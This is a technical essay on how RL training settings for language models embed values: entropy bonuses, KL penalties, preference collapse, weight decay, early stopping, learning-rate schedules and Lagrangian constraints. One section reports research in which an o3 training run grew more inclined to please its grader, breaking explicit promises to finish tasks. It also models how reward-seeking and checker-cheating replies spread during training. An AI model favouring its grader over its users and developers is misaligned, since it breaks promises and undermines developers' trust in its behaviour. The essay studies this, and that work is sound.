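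Ties are an exception. If two bug fixes earn exactly the same reward, any positive c makes them equally likely at the optimum. If there is also a KL penalty with coefficient β, the policy's odds between the two fixes equal the reference model's odds raised to the power β/(c + β). When c equals β, for example, odds of nine to one in the reference model become three to one in the policy. So even a tiny exploration bonus can affect which fix users get, if training comes close to the optimum.

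The schedule is another clue, since a team that wants only exploration should be willing to fade the bonus out before training ends. The team could also replace the bonus with a minimum entropy. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) explains that a bonus keeps encouraging randomness, while a minimum lets the policy become more deterministic until it reaches that limit. But a minimum can serve either purpose, so the team still has to explain what would be wrong with a finished model that fell below it.

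The team's evaluations may settle the question. If the team wants varied answers, we would expect it to sample many replies to the same prompt and count the distinct recommendations or methods. Entropy per token is a poor substitute for that count, because a model can vary its adjectives while always recommending the same treatment. The coefficient on a per-token entropy bonus also isn't comparable to c in the formula above, which applies to whole replies. If the product always returns the most probable reply, users never see the spread.

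### How a perfect reward model can erase a minority

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that a KL penalty can distort people's preferences even if the reward model has learned them perfectly. With a 70 to 30 split, the reward model gives the majority's answer odds of 7 to 3. The best policy's odds are

(reference odds) × (7/3)^(1/β)

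| Reference, majority's answer to minority's | β | Majority's answer under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1 | 70% |
| 50 to 50 | 0.1 | 99.98% |
| 90 to 10 | 1 | 95% |
| 10 to 90 | 1 | 21% |

Only the first row reproduces what people want. In the second, the small β raises the odds to the tenth power, so the minority's answer appears about once in 4,800 replies. Slocum and colleagues say that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the second row the ordinary case. In the last two rows, the reference model's own bias also affects the result, and in the final row it reverses the majority.

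Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form preference collapse, in which minority preferences have almost no influence on the model. They attribute it mainly to the reference model. When they sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, the reference usually assigned almost all of the pair's probability to one reply, possibly because longer replies have much lower probabilities. Juneja and colleagues' guarantee that every reply keeps some probability helps little here, because a reply at 0.02 percent is, for most purposes, no different from one at zero.

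The remedy is to drop the reference and use an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1. Xiao and colleagues call the result preference matching, meaning that each reply's probability is proportional to exp(r). The proof takes one line. Let S be the sum of exp(r) over all replies, and let π_match be the policy with probabilities exp(r)/S. Then

Σ π(y) · r(y) + H(π) = ln S − KL(π ‖ π_match)

The policy doesn't affect S, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the policy equals π_match. The researchers also prove that, among regularizers that depend only on a reply's probability, only this one achieves matching, apart from versions with added terms that don't affect the optimum. A coefficient of 2 would turn a 70 to 30 split into 60 to 40, and a coefficient of 0.5 would turn it into 84 to 16.

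The coefficient of 1 is right only when the rewards are log odds, so a team that rescales the rewards has to rescale the coefficient too.

Removing the reference can lead a model to produce nonsense. Suppose a sensible reply scores 5 points higher than each of 1,000 nonsensical ones. With an entropy coefficient of 1, the best policy gives the sensible reply only 13 percent of the time, because there are so many nonsensical ones. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the plain method made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF.

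They therefore applied the entropy term only to replies that were likely enough under the reference model, and applied a KL penalty to the rest. The table gives the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, and zero means a perfect match.

| Model | Standard RLHF | Entropy for plausible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.16 | 0.68 |

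Both models are old and small by current standards, so these figures show that the method can work, but not how much it would help a current model. The Llama result is for β = 1. At β = 0.1 the improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. Matching also made the Llama model's replies longer, from 108 to 254 tokens at β = 1. Its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 even though the match improved, which is another reason not to use entropy to measure how well a model represents different opinions.

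A KL penalty gives the entropy bonus and the pull toward the reference model the same weight. Slocum and colleagues keep both terms but weight them separately. With an entropy coefficient of 1 and a reference weight of 0.1, a 90 to 10 reference shifts a 70 to 30 preference only to 74 to 26, whereas equal weights of 1 would shift it to 95 to 5. The reference still discourages gibberish, since a reply whose log-probability under it is 500 nats lower loses 50 units of reward. In practice, they got the best results with less entropy than fully matching the preference requires, because quality began to decline at higher settings.

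Both methods match the reward model, which may not reflect the preferences of the people who trained it. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) argues that when groups have different preferences, the majority's preferences dominate a single reward model. In a controlled test, learning separate rewards for the groups raised accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. An entropy bonus can't restore a preference that the reward model never learned.

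### Collapse as the correct solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that gives the same answer every time may have solved the stated problem correctly rather than gotten stuck in training. Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the better reply is about 10⁴³ times as likely under the best policy. An entropy bonus of the same size, without a reference, gives the same ratio. A better optimizer would then produce less variety, and more exploration would only help it find the higher-reward reply sooner.

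They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

The fix adds reward to replies that score above a chosen threshold. Each gets just enough to make up for being less probable under the reference than the most probable reply in that group. If the reference gives the answer 1 nine times as often as 2 and β is 0.01, the answer 2 needs an extra 0.01 · ln 9, or about 0.022. With this change, many runs gave the two answers about equally often and still earned nearly full reward.

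The threshold is a value-laden choice. Every reply above it becomes equally likely at the optimum, so whoever sets it has to decide which differences in quality are small enough to ignore. That decision is trivial when the replies are the numbers 1 and 2, but not when they are two treatments with slightly different side effects.

The optimum doesn't fully explain the experiment, because with equal rewards the best policy keeps the reference's ratio between the two answers. The answer 2 should therefore have survived unless the starting model almost never gave it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation based on how training proceeds. Under idealized gradient ascent on the average reward, the push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have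 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.2. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, so the pushes are 0.10 and 0.06, and the more common answer's lead grows.

The paper calls collapse inevitable under this objective, even with equal rewards. But when rewards are equal, collapse could take very long, because the advantages approach zero as the wrong answers disappear. The proof also covers only the average reward. Adding a large enough entropy bonus changes the objective and therefore the solution.

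The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the fraction of sampled answers that match the one being rewarded. If six of eight samples answer "1" and two answer "2", and each earns a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4. Training then has a stable point where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward. In a grid world with four equally good regions, standard GRPO settled mostly on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the scaled version covered all four.

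Making probabilities proportional to rewards works well when zero reward means failure, as it does for a correctness check. It makes less sense for a reward model trained on preferences, because only the differences between its scores have meaning. Scores of 1 and 3 would give a 25 to 75 split, but adding 10 to both would change the split to 46 to 54. A team that wants to reproduce a 70 to 30 preference should use the entropy term instead.

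### Whether answers should match the population

Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 percent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 percent education and job training, 15 percent a universal basic income and 10 percent lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference policy gives the four answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would recommend the minimum wage 99.996 percent of the time. If millions of people asked, almost all of them would hear the same view, and it could look like a consensus. Xiao and colleagues give a commercial example, in which a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

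But matching works across many conversations, and each person usually has only one. Someone who asks about inequality once would get a view chosen at random, with no sign that others exist. A reply that lists all four options and how many people support each would serve that person better, and a model could give that reply every time, with no entropy. Matching makes the most sense when people use the model's samples to represent a population, as the restaurant chain might.

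The population being matched is also usually the labelers, who may differ a lot from the users. Labelers sometimes disagree because of error rather than a difference of opinion. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate in the preference data they used, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random noise. If everyone prefers the same answer but people pick the wrong one 30 percent of the time, the data look the same as a real 70 to 30 split in preferences. Matching that split would then reproduce errors that favoring the majority would correct. Asking the same labelers twice would help tell the two cases apart.

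On factual questions, a model that matches the spread of labelers' answers repeats their misconceptions as often as they hold them. Xiao and colleagues therefore want models to match labelers only on questions with no single correct answer. Someone has to decide which questions those are, and it won't always be easy. For example, the question of what reduces inequality is partly factual.

Some spread can still be useful on factual questions, because people may be able to judge the model's confidence from its probabilities. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, Slocum and colleagues found that training with more entropy made a model's probabilities match its accuracy more closely, without reducing the accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that calibration is worse when entropy collapse is more severe. The benefit depends on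 someone reading the probabilities, since a user who sees only one randomly sampled answer gets wrong answers more often when the spread is wider.

More entropy also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest group of grade-school problems, the higher-entropy model needed 84 attempts to match standard DPO's result with 128. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

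Matching is hardest to defend when a minority wants something harmful. If 2 percent of labelers prefer a reply that explains how to get around a medication's dose limit, a matched model gives that reply one time in 50. A small β would nearly eliminate it, so the amplification that suppresses minority opinions would prevent harm here. But that protection depends on the majority being right. If 60 percent of labelers find medication warnings tedious, the best policy at β = 0.1 with an even reference omits them 98 percent of the time. Under either setting, how often patients get a warning depends on labelers' preferences. If patients need the warning, the team should require it separately and use entropy only to vary the acceptable replies.

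### Randomness near a hazard

In robotics and other control tasks, an entropy bonus can make a policy choose a bad situation. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. An agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions lead to a reward of 1 and the rest lead to −20. In the bad state, every action leads to −1.

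The agent should choose the good state and then act precisely. With an entropy coefficient of 1, however, the best policy chooses each state in proportion to the sum of exp(reward) over its actions, weighted by their share of the range. Ignoring a slight discount on later rewards, this sum is 0.1 · e¹, or 0.27, for the good state and e⁻¹, or 0.37, for the bad one, so the policy enters the bad state about 58 percent of the time. It often avoids the good state because acting precisely there adds little entropy. Random mistakes aren't the cause, since it would almost never pick a −20 action in the good state. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would choose the good state almost every time.

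Zhang and colleagues emphasize that this happens after training has converged, so better exploration wouldn't fix it. They also trained a simulated four-rotor drone to follow a path. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximizes reward plus entropy, learned the task with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics, while PPO succeeded.

The same tendency can improve safety. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied an agent walking near a cliff, with heavy penalties for falling. With a larger entropy coefficient, the agent's most likely path ran further from the edge, where more actions are safe, but took longer to reach the goal. In further tests, policies trained with larger coefficients were generally better at staying safe when the researchers added noise to their actions.

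The two results are compatible. In both, entropy steers the agent away from states with few good actions. Those states are dangerous at the cliff, but the quadrotor must pass through them to succeed. A team therefore needs to know whether such states lead to danger or success in its own task before it relies on an entropy bonus for safety.

The cliff result also concerns the most likely path, but a policy with an entropy bonus gives every action some probability. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty for falling gives the same most likely path as forbidding it, but that no finite penalty gives exactly the same policy. The difference matters for an agent that samples its actions. If it has a 1 percent chance of deleting the wrong record at each step, it will more likely than not have done so within 69 steps. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) observes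 that policies trained this way act randomly where actions matter little and purposefully where they matter a lot. But how much an action matters here depends on its effect on the reward, so if losing a record barely lowers the reward, training gives the policy little incentive to avoid it.

*Guardian* (2025) separates the two concerns with a fixed rule that marks each action as permitted or forbidden in each state. The policy can spread its probability only over the permitted actions, so engineers can tune the entropy coefficient without making a forbidden action possible. The rule has to look ahead, because a permitted action could still lead to a state from which every option is bad, and the entropy bonus might make the policy more likely to enter that state.

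## Weight decay, early stopping and other optimizer settings

Weight decay, the learning rate and the number of training steps are stabilizers in many runs. But weight decay can also pull a model toward its original behavior, and ending a run early can have the same effect as a KL penalty, even if the training objective doesn't include one. Reviewers can miss these effects more easily than those of KL penalties and entropy bonuses, which are calculated from the policy's probabilities, because these settings concern only the model's parameters and the length of the run.

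### What weight decay does in a large model

At each step, AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, moves every parameter according to the gradient and then shrinks it by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient, λ. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, describe 0.1 as a kind of default for λ in pretraining.

Weight decay is traditionally used to prevent overfitting, since a network with small weights can't fit the noise in its data as closely. But overfitting is hardly a concern in pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only once. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and found almost no gap between its performance on training text and on new text, even without decay. The runs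 with decay still ended with a lower training loss.

Their explanation is that weight decay changes the effective learning rate. A step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so keeping the weights small has much the same effect as taking larger steps. To test this, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate throughout training, so that the rate divided by the length of the weight vector matched that of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided. This is strong evidence that decay is a stabilizer, because they could remove it and get the same loss curve by adjusting the learning rate. However, they compared only the loss, and two models with the same loss can behave differently.

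The match also required 32-bit arithmetic. Most language model training uses bfloat16, which keeps 7 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23. The run without decay diverged in that format. In a test at a learning rate of 0.001, all the bfloat16 runs without decay failed late in training and never recovered, while those with decay remained stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the failure but slowed training.

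"Stability" can also refer to the curvature of the loss. Under plain gradient descent, steps start to overshoot when the steepest curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size, and training tends to push the curvature up to about that limit. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) measured how weight decay affects this in small image networks. In one network the limit was 100, and standard theory predicted that a decay of 0.02 would lower it to 99.98. The curvature instead settled near 80, but the loss still rose and fell from step to step, so training had not become steady. An engineer who logs weight decay as "for stability" has good evidence if the concern is divergence in bfloat16, but weaker evidence if it is curvature.

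The choice of λ can also affect fine-tuning. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including one in safety alignment. Models pretrained with λ above 0.1 generally learned the tasks better. In one group, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly increased the pretrained model's text-prediction loss, from 2.609 to 2.621, but made the model noticeably better at reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. A pretraining team that chooses λ to minimize this loss may therefore give the alignment team a model that is harder to train. A customer might also find it easier to train safe behavior out of a model that fine-tunes well, but none of the twelve tasks measured this.

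Weight decay often has a tiny direct effect on parameters during alignment training. With D'Angelo and colleagues' default settings and λ at 0.1, a parameter that received no gradient would shrink to about a fifth of its size over 50,000 steps. In an alignment run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, the same λ would shrink it by 0.01 percent. A team that finds this setting in an inherited configuration can probably remove it without changing the model's behavior, and checking this with a run without weight decay would take little compute.

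### Where the decay pulls

Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero, and the behavior at zero depends on how the model is parameterized. Consider a model with a single parameter, the log odds of giving a medication warning, which starts at −2.2 because the original model gives the warning 10 percent of the time. If the reward doesn't depend on the warning, decay draws the parameter to zero and the warning rate rises to 50 percent. If the engineers instead freeze the −2.2 and train a correction that is added to it, decay draws the correction to zero and the warning rate stays at 10 percent.

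The second arrangement resembles training with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. The engineers freeze the original weights W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to them:

W = W₀ + BA

Weight decay on an adapter's matrices B and A shrinks their product, which pulls the model back toward its original weights. In *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Tian, Huang and Kira (2024) note that an older method, which penalizes the squared distance between the current and starting weights, becomes ordinary weight decay when the starting weights are zero. Decaying an adapter toward zero has the same purpose as the older method and needs no stored copy of the original model.

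Tian and colleagues want this pull because a fine-tuned model that stays near a good original tends to cope better with unfamiliar data. Like a KL penalty to a reference, it favors the original model's behavior, which raises the same question of whether anyone has examined that behavior. Distance between weights is also a cruder measure of closeness than KL, since a small change in the weights might remove a warning while a much larger one might change nothing a user would notice. They found that applying the distance penalty equally to every layer worked poorly, because a large coefficient kept the model from learning the new task and a small one gave too little protection. Their method therefore applies the penalty only to layers whose recent progress conflicts with the current gradient.

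The swap test from earlier is useful here, although the configuration file doesn't list a target to swap. When a team moves from full training to an adapter and copies the weight decay setting, weight decay starts pulling the model toward its original weights instead of toward zero. If the team later merges the adapter and trains a new one, the target becomes the merged model.

Weight decay also acts more strongly on a low-rank adapter. If each step shrinks both B and A by 1 percent, their product shrinks by 1.99 percent, so the same λ removes what the adapter has learned about twice as fast as it would shrink an ordinary weight. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each matrix by the square root of the intended factor. The effect may still be weak in a short run. Over 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003, with λ at 0.1, the uncorrected product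 loses about 0.2 percent to decay. A much larger λ suggests that someone meant to keep the model close to the original, and the team should find out why.

### Uneven effects in image classifiers

A setting can improve average performance while shifting errors from one group to another. The clearest measurements of this come from image classifiers, so they are more useful for deciding what to check in a language model than for predicting the results.

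Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. Women appear in 94 percent of the images labeled blond, so a network that partly relies on gender can do well on average while making more mistakes on blond men. The researchers scored each network by its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. Training with zero weight decay gave the lowest score, about 5 points below the score with the best weight decay setting.

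The ranking reversed when they retrained only the network's last layer, using a small set of images in which hair color and gender were unrelated. The network trained without decay was now the best of all. Strong decay had made the last layer rely less on gender, but it hadn't improved what the earlier layers had learned about hair. A team that stopped after the first measurement would have classified weight decay as a fairness setting, while a team that always retrains the last layer could reasonably set it to zero. (On a set of satellite images, some decay did help the earlier layers.)

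Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022) that training on random crops of each image, a popular form of data augmentation, could harm particular classes while raising average accuracy. Some classes in ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, lost as much as 20 percent in accuracy. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues later found in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2023) that ambiguous labels had exaggerated the harm. When they accepted any correct label for an image, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11.

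Some of the remaining harm came from overlap between classes. A crop of a car may show little except a wheel, so the network learned to answer "car" when shown a wheel. Cropping the wheel images less wouldn't have fixed this, because the cause was the cropping of car images. Weight decay in a language model is unlikely to have effects of the same size. But the example shows why a team that finds a model giving fewer warnings on one kind of question might have to look for the cause in its training on another kind.

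### Early stopping as a hidden KL penalty

Suppose a run has no fixed reference model, and each update is penalized only for its KL divergence from the policy just before it, with weight η. A larger η means smaller steps. This is like resetting the reference model after every update. Under ideal conditions, each update multiplies every reply's probability by exp(r(y)/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. After T updates the factors combine:

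π_T(y) = π_0(y) · exp(T · r(y)/η) / Z

This is the best policy under a KL penalty to the starting model π_0 with

β = η / T

Stopping after T updates therefore has the same effect as training to completion with that penalty, even though the configuration has no KL term for the starting model. For example, let the starting model give a medication warning 90 percent of the time, and let a faulty reward model score the bare answer 0.3 higher. With η at 100, the share of warnings depends on when the run ends:

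| Updates | Equivalent β | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 87% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 2% |

If an engineer extends the run from 400 updates to 1,000 because the hardware is available, the warning rate falls by more than half, even though no coefficient has changed. The stopping time is then a hidden preference term, because it determines how much of the starting model's behavior remains when the reward favors something else.

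Stopping early also strengthens an existing KL penalty. With η at 100 and a fixed penalty of β = 0.1 toward the starting model, the policy after 1,000 updates matches that of a converged run with β = 0.158. Runs with the same β but different lengths are therefore not comparable.

In real training, unlike in this ideal case, the optimizer works from a limited number of samples and doesn't solve each small problem exactly. A change made for one prompt also affects others because they share parameters. So we can't calculate an exact β from the number of steps. Still, the derivation agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

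If training runs to convergence and a single reply has the highest reward, the policy ends up giving that reply every time, regardless of the starting model or η. The penalty for leaving the previous policy is a true stabilizer in this case, because its anchor moves with the policy and so doesn't affect the final result. A penalty for leaving a fixed reference would still affect the result, however long training ran.

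When several replies tie for the highest reward, training preserves the starting model's proportions among them. When replies are nearly tied, those proportions change slowly. Raising a reply from 10 to 99 percent takes about 680 updates at η = 100 if its reward is higher by 1, but 68,000 if its reward is higher by 0.01. Training can therefore look finished on questions where rewards differ a lot when it has barely begun on questions where they are close. A flat average reward curve doesn't show whether training has finished on the close ones.

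Teams often keep the checkpoint that does best on a separate measure, and the choice of measure can be value-laden too. Izmailov and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on the worst-served group when they trained networks with methods designed to protect such groups. On many datasets these methods did well only with early stopping, because accuracy for the worst-served group fell later in training. A team that stopped at the best average accuracy could have kept a different network, with worse results for that group. *Tulu 3* likewise used mathematics and instruction following as its measures, and so accepted whatever other behavior the model had at the chosen step.

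### Update limits and learning-rate schedules

In the derivation, only the ratio of η to T matters. Halving η, which lets each update move the policy further, has the same effect as doubling the number of updates. A limit on update size is therefore a stabilizer in a run that converges, but in a run of fixed length it also affects how far the policy moves from its starting point.

PPO's clipping range matters most for replies that start out rare. If each batch raises a favored reply's probability to the limit of a 0.2 range, a factor of 1.2, a reply that starts at 10 percent passes 50 percent after 9 batches, while one that starts at one in a million needs 72. With a range of 0.3, they need 7 and 51 batches. In a run of 60 batches, the wider range could therefore make a formerly negligible reply the usual one, whether that reply is a clever proof or a way to cheat the checker.

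A learning-rate schedule changes the step size during the run, which in the ideal case means a different η for each update. The equivalent penalty then follows from a sum:

1/β = 1/η₁ + 1/η₂ + … + 1/η_T

Only the total step size matters, so large steps early and small steps late give the same policy as the reverse. A common schedule lowers the learning rate to zero along half a cosine wave, so its average is half its peak. Four hundred updates on that schedule have the same effect as 200 at the peak rate, and in the example above they would leave the warning rate at 83 percent instead of 73. Replacing a constant learning rate with a cosine schedule therefore changes how much training the model gets, unless the team also adjusts the peak or the number of updates.

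A real network might not follow this rule, since large early steps could lead it to a different solution that fits the data equally well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such solutions by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, which also makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Some runs used cosine learning-rate schedules, with and without restarts, and others used cyclic schedules, in which the rate repeatedly rises and falls. They then searched for pairs of runs in which the one that fit the bad advice better also scored as better aligned.

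On 24 test questions, the largest such gap was 17 points on a 100-point scale. On sets of 200 or more questions, it was at most about 4 points. A team using the small test could have concluded that the schedule strongly affects alignment, when most of the difference was noise. Training loss did predict misalignment. In most combinations of model and dataset tested, the more closely a model fitted the bad examples, the more it misbehaved elsewhere.

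In this setting, the schedule passes the tests for a stabilizer when the loss is held equal, but the amount of training doesn't. The evidence comes only from supervised training of adapters, and the comparison of schedules covers only one model and one dataset. Reinforcement learning may be more sensitive, because early steps change which replies the policy samples later.

### What else changes as a run gets longer

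Longer training can change a model's conduct even when nobody meant to reward anything harmful. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the model was becoming more inclined to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, at the expense of its users or developers.

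A model that pleases its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on made-up documents. In one test, the first copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

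| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also generally increased during the run, though its strength varied by evaluation. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests the model was becoming more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

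A team choosing between these checkpoints by task performance alone would not have seen any of this. But one run is not enough to conclude that longer training always has this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the reason for the conflicting results is unclear.

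Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The ideal updates above already show how a trait can spread without being the target of the reward. If a share p of replies have the trait, and they earn g more reward on average than the rest, the share grows at each update by approximately

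p · (1 − p) · g / η

A trait can become more common if it tends to accompany extra reward, even if it doesn't cause it. Suppose one reply in 1,000 shows signs of guessing what the grader will reward, and such replies earn 0.05 more. With η at 100 and no other differences in reward, their share is 0.3 percent after 2,000 updates, 13 percent after 10,000 and 96 percent after 20,000.

Variety in the training tasks may make this worse. If a trick works in only one of 100 environments, only a hundredth of the training reinforces it, while all of the training can reinforce a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model, where reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough. Teams usually add environments to make a model more capable, so they might not think of this as changing the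 model's preferences.

Saved checkpoints let a team look for such traits at several points in training without retraining the model. But early checks need large samples. In the example, a team would need about 1,100 replies from the checkpoint at 2,000 updates to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the trait at least once.

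## Writing a requirement as a constraint

If a team finds that a coefficient protects something it can't trade away, such as medication warnings, it can write a limit into the training problem, like "at most 5 percent of replies omit the warning." An algorithm then finds the coefficient. But someone still has to choose the limit, and a badly written constraint can permit the harm it was meant to prevent.

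### Costs, limits and multipliers

In a constrained MDP, a cost function assigns a number to each step, just as the reward does, and each cost has a limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the goal as

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R and J_C are the policy's expected total reward and expected total cost.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers choose the fine and get whatever collision rate results, which may be high if trips pay well. In constrained reinforcement learning, they choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

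The usual way to adjust the fine is the Lagrangian method. The fine is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the method combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the policy to raise L, which means maximizing reward minus λ times cost.
2. Estimate the average cost from samples, and set λ to max(0, λ + α · (J_C − d)), where α is the multiplier's step size.

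The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, when there is room to spare. (The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used for β works in a similar way, with distance from the reference in place of cost.)

In the earlier medication example, a faulty reward model scores the bare answer 0.3 higher than the answer with the warning, the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, and β = 0.1. Without a constraint, the best policy omits the warning 95 percent of the time. The constraint counts each omission as 1 and sets d at 0.05, so the policy may omit the warning at most 5 percent of the time. The table assumes that α is 0.1 and that the policy reaches its optimum after every change in λ.

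| Multiplier updates | λ | Replies without the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 17% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 9% |
| 40 | 0.57 | 6% |

The multiplier settles at 0.594, where the omission rate is exactly 5 percent. With α at 1, the first update overshoots and cuts the omission rate to 0.2 percent, and after ten updates it has risen back to 4.4 percent. Both runs end at the same policy.

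A fixed penalty of 0.594 per omission would also give 5 percent, but only with this reward model. If the team retrained the reward model and the new one favored the bare answer by 0.6, omissions would rise to 51 percent under the same fixed penalty. The multiplier would rise to 0.894 and keep omissions at 5 percent.

### Which of the settings carry values

| Setting | Kind | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
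| Definition of the cost | Value-laden | Which harms the constraint covers |
| Limit | Value-laden | How much of the harm is acceptable |
| Average, worst cases or every reply | Value-laden | Whether good replies can make up for bad ones |
| Prompts on which the team measures the cost | Value-laden | Whose questions count, and how much |
| Multiplier's step size and starting value | Stabilizer | How quickly training reaches the limit |
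| Damping | Stabilizer | How much the cost swings around the limit |

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei call the limit "a human-selected hyperparameter". That is accurate, but it puts the limit in the same class as the step size, and a team that stores both in one configuration file might change the limit as casually as the step size.

The stabilizers qualify as such only if the run is long enough. If the medication run had stopped after ten multiplier updates, the finished model would have omitted the warning in 17 percent of replies with the small step size and 4.4 percent with the large one. The starting value can matter too. Achiam and colleagues tried starting a multiplier at 1,000 to make a simulated agent cautious from the beginning. The agent stayed within its limit but could earn much less reward.

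### The argument against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. This is partly because the penalty's coefficient, unlike a step size, determines which problem the optimizer solves, and lowering it can be mistaken for routine tuning. They add that in some problems no coefficient gives the right answer.

Their example is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. Since cos x falls as x grows, the answer is the largest permitted x, which is arcsin 0.5, or about 0.524. With a fixed penalty weight c, the problem becomes minimizing cos x + c · sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c · sin x, is negative, so the curve bulges upward and its lowest point is always at x = 0 or x = π/2.

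| c | Sum at x = 0 | Sum at x = 0.524 | Sum at x = π/2 | Where the minimum is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | π/2, where sin x is 1 |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.577 | π/2, where sin x is 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | Both ends |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0, where cos x is at its highest |

A coefficient below 1 is too small to enforce the limit, and one above 1 enforces it by sacrificing the whole objective. Even 0.577, the correct Lagrange multiplier for this problem, fails as a fixed coefficient. The plain Lagrangian method also fails, because it doesn't converge, but with enough damping it found the correct x for all eight limits Ramirez and colleagues tried.

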